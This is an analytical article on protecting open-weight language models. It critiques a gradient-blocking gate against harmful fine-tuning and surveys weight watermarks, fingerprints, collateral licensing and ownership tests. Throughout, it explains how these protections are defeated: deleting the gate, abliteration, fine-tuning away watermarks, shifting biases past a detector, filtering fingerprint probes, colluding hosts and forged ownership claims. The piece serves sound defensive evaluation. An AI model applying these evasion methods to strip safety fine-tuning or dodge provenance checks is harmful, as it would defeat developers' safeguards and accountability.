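A perfect test result needs even closer scrutiny than a good one. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) reported a safeguard that left models no more harmful after an attack than before it in all six tests. In unprotected models, the same attacks raised the share of harmful answers from 1–7 per cent to 21.5–78 per cent.

The safeguard is a gate placed after the model's last transformer layer. When someone runs the model, the gate has practically no effect on the output. When someone trains it, the gate inspects each example's internal vector h and calculates

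r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The developer chooses the fixed matrix W so that hW is close to zero for a set of known harmful examples. If r(h) is at or below a threshold, the gate sets the gradient to zero, and the example teaches the earlier layers nothing.

For example, suppose h has two entries and the known harmful examples lie almost entirely along the first. W then keeps only the second entry. A harmful vector (3, 0.01) has a ratio of about 0.003, and a safe vector (3, 1) has a ratio of about 0.32. With a threshold of 0.01, the gate blocks the harmful vector and lets the safe one through.

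Huang and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to block all the harmful examples the developer holds. They assume that these include the attacker's training data, and in two of the three datasets they used the same 100 examples to build the gate and to attack the model. The attack trained only the last five transformer layers, all of which come before the gate. Each training step therefore changed a weight w to

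w − η · 0 = w,

where η is the learning rate. (Some optimisers also shrink weights slightly at each step regardless of the gradient.) Since the weights stay where they are, the examples remain blocked at every later step. The model after the attack is then essentially the model before it, and identical scores are what one would expect. The experiment confirms that the gate's software works, but it does not measure resistance to an attacker with other data.

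The result also assumes that the attacker leaves the gate in place. Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain it, arguing that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But the model can run without the gate, so an attacker who removed it would lose nothing, like a user who deletes a signature check from a readable program. Huang and colleagues suggest merging the gate's calculations into a neighbouring layer to make removal harder, and describe their work on this as a preliminary feasibility check. Until someone shows that removal is difficult, the six results apply only to people who train the model with the gate intact. Abliteration would probably work even with the gate in place, because it uses no gradients.

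Further training can remove the gate's protection. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues kept training a protected model on harmless data unlike the data they had used to set the threshold. The gate continued to block every harmful example at a low learning rate, but eventually blocked none at a rate 30 times higher. The gate also interferes with legitimate training. On the hardest dataset, it blocked 21 per cent of safe examples for one model and 31 per cent for the other.

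### The claim a passed test supports

Qi and colleagues compare a limited security claim to the rating of a household safe. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and nobody assumes it covers longer attacks or other tools.

A developer could make a similar claim about a model. For example, the developer could report testing full fine-tuning, LoRA and abliteration, with 40 settings each, five seeds per setting and $500 of computing, and finding that no attack produced a model that both scored above 0.2 for harmfulness and kept nine-tenths of the original's ability. If the tests included harmless training data, this would be good evidence that ordinary users won't remove the safeguard by accident. It would also be some evidence about attackers who download standard tools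 and have little money.

Testing a safeguard does not prove it secure, however many attacks the developer tries. A proof covers every attack in a stated class, including those nobody has thought of. Repeated runs of one attack can support a statistical claim about that attack, but not about new ones, because future attackers will not choose at random from the tester's list. They will see the released weights and the published tests, and look for whatever the tests left out.

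A failed test is much more conclusive than a passed one, which sets no lower limit on what an attacker has to pay. A single attack that stays within the budget and leaves the model useful refutes the claim, and its cost is an upper limit on what the attacker has to pay. The developer can use this figure to calculate how much the attacker saves.

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported attacking it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

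## Proving ownership after release

A developer who publishes a model cannot stop people from copying it, and a determined attacker can defeat most safeguards. The developer may still be able to show that a product or a text came from its model. This helps mainly against companies, which have customers and assets and answer to courts.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) mentions two cases from 2024. In one, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after outsiders queried it and found that it was an uncredited derivative of another open model. In the other, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a private Mistral model that the company had shared for early access.

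### Why the watermark has to be in the weights

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^ℓᵢ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂ + …).

A company that runs its own model can add a watermark as the model generates text. In a common design, the server uses a secret key to mark some tokens as green and slightly raises their logits before it picks the next token. The text reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce, and anyone with the key can count them.

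Adding a watermark while picking tokens fails for an open-weight model because the user runs the code that picks them and can remove the watermarking step. The owner therefore has to change the weights themselves, so that ordinary generation produces watermarked text.

Christ and colleagues mark a model by changing the biases of its last layer, which are constants added to the logits. For each token, they draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and add it to that token's bias. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the secret key. If ε is 0.5, a typical increase of 0.5 multiplies a token's probability by about 1.65 relative to that of a token whose bias did not change.

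To test a suspect model, the owner subtracts the original biases w from the suspect's biases c, multiplies each difference by the matching entry of Δ, and adds up the results:

score = (c − w) · Δ.

Suppose the vocabulary has n = 50,000 tokens and ε is 0.5. For an unaltered copy, c − w equals Δ, so the score is the sum of the squares of Δ's entries, which averages ε²n = 12,500 with a standard deviation of 79. For a model whose biases are equally far from the originals but unrelated to the key, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 56. A threshold of 6,250, halfway between the two averages, easily separates the two cases.

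### The definition of unremovability

Christ and colleagues define security with a removability game:

1. The challenger draws a secret key and the original weights.
2. The challenger adds the watermark and gives the attacker the result.
3. The attacker returns a modified version.
4. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the loss of quality, compared with the original, is at most a set limit.

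The watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning. The theorem for the weight test measures the loss of quality as the distance between the modified and original biases.

As mentioned earlier, the proof assumes that the attacker, who sees w + Δ, does not know in which direction the originals lie. If he adds a change u, the score becomes

Δ · Δ + u · Δ.

The first term is about 12,500. The second averages 0, because the attacker cannot aim u against Δ, and its standard deviation is ε times the length of u. To have a one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing the score below 6,250, he needs a u about 4,050 long, whereas Δ is about 112 long. A u that long would change a typical bias by 18 and turn the model's text into nonsense. Someone who knew the original biases could lower the score to 6,250 by moving the biases halfway back to them, a distance of 56.

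The theorem's limit on quality loss is εn/√log n, or about 6,300 in this example. An attacker who moves the biases that far would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. This chance shrinks only as a power of n, so it isn't strictly negligible, and the limit must be slightly lower for the theorem to hold.

Distance between biases is also a poor measure of a model's quality. Adding the same number to every bias changes no probability, because the softmax function cancels it. The published detector accepts a model only if its biases lie within a distance of ½ε²n of the watermarked ones, which is 6,250 here. An attacker who adds 28 to every bias moves them 6,261 and escapes detection without changing how the model works. The owner can prevent this by subtracting the average from each list of biases before the test.

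The proof that the weight test rarely flags an unrelated model also contains a mistake. It gives the squared length of Δ as about ε²n², but the correct value is about ε²n. As a result, unrelated biases at the edge of the permitted distance could pass the test about 2 per cent of the time, however large the vocabulary. To fix this, the owner can divide the score by ε times the distance between the suspect model's biases and the original biases. For any biases chosen without knowledge of the key, the result follows a standard normal distribution, so the owner can calculate the exact chance of a false alarm. An unaltered copy would score about 224 standard deviations above the mean.

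### Detecting the watermark in text

An owner often has only text. In that case, Christ and colleagues add up the entries of Δ for its distinct tokens. With 100 distinct tokens and ε at 0.5, unrelated text scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If a watermarked model chose each token from many equally likely ones, each token would add about ε² = 0.25, for a total of about 25.

Real text usually scores lower. After "The capital of France is", the model will write "Paris" almost regardless of the biases, so the watermark is detectable only where several next tokens are plausible. The theorem for text therefore requires enough distinct tokens, enough unpredictability and high enough quality. It also assumes that attackers change only the last layer's biases.

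The guarantee is weak for short passages. Christ and colleagues bound the chance of missing a watermark by exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε at 0.3, the bound is 44 per cent for 100 distinct tokens, and most of their test responses had fewer. Detection in the experiments was better than the bound suggests. On OPT-1.3B, an open-weight model with 1.3 billion parameters, the test detected at least 80 per cent of responses when ε was 0.5 or more.

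They also attacked the larger OPT-6.7B by adding random noise to its biases. With ε at 0.6 or more, noise as strong as the watermark left the detection rate above 80 per cent. Noise five times as strong reduced text quality almost to zero. But random noise is the kind of blind attack that the theorem covers, and a real attacker can use more effective ones.

### Models without output biases

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *OpenMarkX* that many open models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, have no biases in the last layer. The developer of such a model has to add the biases as a new component, which an attacker can easily find and delete. The proof's main assumption then fails completely, because anyone who knows the architecture knows that the original biases were zero.

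Developers can put a watermark into a model's existing weights. GaussMark adds random noise to one of the MLP matrices. To test a text, the owner calculates how a small change to each of those weights would affect the text's probability, then checks whether these effects correlate with the noise. Developers can also train the model to imitate a copy of itself that favours green tokens. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds the watermark into the matrix that produces the logits, but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work.

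### Watermarks after fine-tuning and merging

People who download a model often compress, merge or fine-tune it without meaning to remove a watermark. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether watermarks survive these changes. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens with each version. The table shows the share of passages detected as watermarked when the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary text.

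| Change to the model | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark | Imitation of green tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the original model | 93% | 68% | 50% |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 48% | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 67% | 69% | 75% |

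All three watermarks survived compression, but none survived 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text. The watermark of Christ and colleagues withstood LoRA better partly because LoRA does not change the added biases, but an attacker could delete them.

Fine-tuning probably succeeds where random noise fails because ordinary text indicates which way to change the weights. If the watermark makes the model use a word too often, training on human text pushes the word's probability back down. The attacker may not know the original biases, but he has plenty of good unwatermarked text, so his uncertainty is much smaller than the theorem assumes. In support of this explanation, Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary text erased a green-token watermark, while fine-tuning on watermarked text preserved it.

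Their own method, OpenMark, trains the model and the detector together, and penalises weights from which further training could easily erase the watermark. They tested it by merging a watermarked model with the original at a ratio of 0.5 and measuring detection by AUC, the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. OpenMark scored 0.87 after the merge, compared with 0.79 for an earlier watermark that also used imitation. They did not include the watermark of Christ and colleagues in this comparison.

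A detector with an AUC of 0.87 can still miss most watermarked texts. When the detector was allowed to flag only 1 per cent of ordinary text, OpenMark detected 28 per cent of the merged model's texts, and earlier methods detected at most 14 per cent. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, OpenMark detected 17 per cent. OpenMark also has no proof that removing the watermark would ruin the model.

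Gloaguen and colleagues found that a watermark lasts longer if the model sees far more watermarked text in training. They trained a small GPT-2 model on 9 billion tokens of imitation data instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was 91 per cent with the larger amount and 66 per cent with the smaller. The gain was smaller on web text, where detection was 84 per cent and 73 per cent. This much extra training would be expensive for a large model.

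### Fingerprints and collateral

Detecting a fingerprint takes far less text than detecting a watermark, because the owner chooses the prompt. OML 1.0, the version of OML that Cheng and colleagues consider practical today, is meant to detect unauthorised use after it happens rather than prevent it. The owner fingerprints the model by fine-tuning it on secret pairs of prompts and responses. A host, meaning a company that wants to offer the model to the public, signs a licence, deposits money as collateral and promises to get a permission token for every query.

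Inspectors then pose as ordinary customers and send the host secret prompts. If the host gives the secret response but has no token for that query, it has broken the licence and loses collateral. The host learns the prompt when the owner makes an accusation, so each prompt works only once and the owner needs many. Cheng and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 1,000 with little loss of ability.

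If a host skips the token on a share α of queries, the chance that n independent probes catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α at 5 per cent and 100 probes, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. (An appendix to the paper misprints the chance of escape as 1 − αⁿ, with α now meaning the share of queries that have tokens. Its numerical examples use the correct formula, αⁿ.)

The formula assumes that the host decides at random, for each query, whether to get a token. A dishonest host would more likely get tokens for all queries from some customers and none from others. If it cheats on 5 per cent of accounts and the inspectors use one account, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent, however many probes they send. With ten accounts, the chance is 40 per cent. If the host cheats only on long-standing corporate clients, inspectors who open new accounts will never catch it.

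The formula also assumes that every fingerprint works. If each works independently with probability s, the chance of catching the host becomes 1 − (1 − αs)ⁿ. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned fingerprinted models on a standard set of 50,000 instructions. Of 1,024 fingerprints, 712 survived, compared with 962 of 2,048 and 1,171 of 8,192. Adding fingerprints thus increases the number that survive but reduces the share. The table shows how this affects the chance of catching a host that skips 5 per cent of tokens, using 100 probes.

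| Condition of the fingerprints | Chance of catching the host |
|---|---|
| All work | 99.4% |
| 712 of 1,024 survive fine-tuning | 97% |
| 1,171 of 8,192 survive fine-tuning | 51% |
| The host blocks 94% of them | 26% |
| The host blocks all of them | 0% |

Even an honest host can stop fingerprints from working by adding its own instructions to each customer's prompt. In one test, such instructions reduced the share of working fingerprints to 47 per cent. Cheng and colleagues raised it to 98 per cent by including similar instructions in the fingerprint training. *SAME* (2026) reports that a watermark based on a private vocabulary persisted through fine-tuning on four tasks in a row.

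Deliberate blocking is a greater threat. Nasery and colleagues, most of whom also worked on OML, attacked ten published fingerprinting schemes. They assumed that the host knows the scheme but not the secret prompts, and has no equally good model to use instead. Their attacks defeated 94 to 100 per cent of fingerprints in nine schemes and 65 per cent in the tenth. The models remained useful to ordinary customers.

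They trace these failures to a few shared weaknesses. Many schemes train a model to memorise an exact response, which the host can disrupt by slightly altering the model's output. Models also tend to assign unusually high probability to memorised responses, and some secret prompts look so unnatural that the host can filter them out. Because one countermeasure can defeat every fingerprint of the same kind, the probes do not fail independently. If there is a one-in-five chance that a host has such a countermeasure, no number of probes can raise the chance of catching the host above 80 per cent.

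### Hosts that compare copies

An owner can put different fingerprints in each host's copy, but hosts who pool their copies can compare their outputs. If they answer only when all the copies agree, they never give a response that only one copy has learned.

Cheng and colleagues counter this by sharing fingerprints among copies. Suppose the owner expects at most two hosts to collude and divides all the copies into groups A, B and C. The owner puts one fingerprint into every copy in A and B, another into every copy in A and C, and a third into every copy in B and C. If the colluding hosts' copies are in A and B, both contain the first fingerprint and give the secret response. The owner can then rule out everyone in group C, and repeats the process with new groups until only the colluding hosts remain.

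This method provably works with high probability if the owner embeds enough fingerprints before release. For N copies and up to K colluding hosts, the number needed grows as K² log N + K⁴ log K, so it rises slowly with N but steeply with K. The proof covers colluding hosts who answer only when their copies agree, or who give the majority answer. It assumes that the fingerprints still work, so a host that can block them can evade this method too.

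### False accusations

An ownership test also has to protect innocent developers from dishonest accusers. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that common tests for image classifiers fail to do this. The accuser slightly alters images so that many independently trained classifiers mislabel them in the same way. He then registers the images and their wrong labels, with a secure timestamp, as his model's fingerprint. When a rival later releases a classifier, it gives the registered labels and appears to be a stolen copy.

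The timestamp does not help because the accuser never needs to see the rival's model. In realistic settings, the attack succeeded against every scheme tested, and also worked on Amazon's commercial Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) finds the same weakness in other fingerprinting methods. These attacks used altered images, but a dishonest accuser could register a question that most language models answer the same way.

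A stricter threshold makes false ownership claims harder but also makes it easier for a thief to avoid detection. False claims are still easy if a judge sets the threshold just above the scores of a few independent models, while setting it at the lowest score among known copies lets a thief escape by altering the model slightly.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that a third party register fingerprints and require them to be unique and not generic. The registrar could go further and choose the responses. After the developer submits its secret prompts, the registrar would draw a random word for each from a list of 1,000, and the developer would train the model to give those words. This would prevent the developer from choosing responses that innocent models already give. An innocent model would match one word by chance at most about once in 1,000 tries,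 and five independently drawn words at most about once in 10¹⁵.

The inspector must also be trustworthy, because anyone who knows a secret pair could report a response that the host never gave. The basic version of OML 1.0 therefore assumes an honest inspector. The host's permission tokens protect it from accusations about queries it paid for.

### Comparing two sets of weights

An owner that can get the suspect model's weights can look for a shared origin without having planted anything in its own model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that two models started training from independent random weights.

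As in the earlier shuffling example, their method relies on the fact that no order of a model's hidden units is more likely than another. If the models are independent, shuffling the first model's units should not usually make it less similar to the second. The tester makes, say, 99 shuffled copies and measures how similar each is to the second model. If the unshuffled model is more similar than all 99, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that independent models would give a result this extreme only 1 per cent of the time.

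A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes a unit's weights but not its position. In two unrelated models with only ten hidden units, all the pairs would have matching positions by chance once in 3.6 million cases. The chance is far smaller for real layers, which have thousands of units.

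Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that use the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The developers of one model had copied Llama 2 and trained the copy on another 750 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues also found that the leaked Miqu model derived from Llama 2 70B.

These p-values are exact and require no assumption about how the suspect's developer trained its model. But a thief can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units after copying the model. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this case, which first matches the units by how they respond to the same inputs. It still identified related models after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch. This test does not give exact p-values, but its results on 141 pairs of independent models behaved much like exact p-values.

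*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a similarly clear separation with a different measure. Three known derivatives of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, while seven independent models with the same architecture all scored below 0.00005.

Both methods treat a distilled model as independent, because it does not inherit the original's weights. They also need the suspect model's weights, which a company that offers only an API may refuse to hand over. They show that two models are related but not which came first, so an owner also needs dated records.

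### The limits of a match

A match is weaker evidence when the owner searches widely. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts online came from a watermarked model, and the detector flags 92 per cent of those and 1 per cent of other texts. In a million texts, it would correctly flag 920 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged texts would have come from a watermarked model. A match on one product that the owner already suspects is much stronger evidence.

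A match may also prove less than the owner wants. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) aims only to show that a suspect model behaves like a member of the source model's family, not that the two models are identical. A court would still have to decide whether the licence allowed this use of the source model.

None of these methods prevents misuse, because a harmful answer does its damage before anyone tests it. They also can't identify an anonymous user. Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, so a watermark in a ransom note might show which model wrote it but not who ran it. If each customer's copy has different fingerprints, the owner may be able to tell whose copy leaked, but not who downloaded it afterwards. And if someone runs the model at home, there is no public service for an inspector to query.
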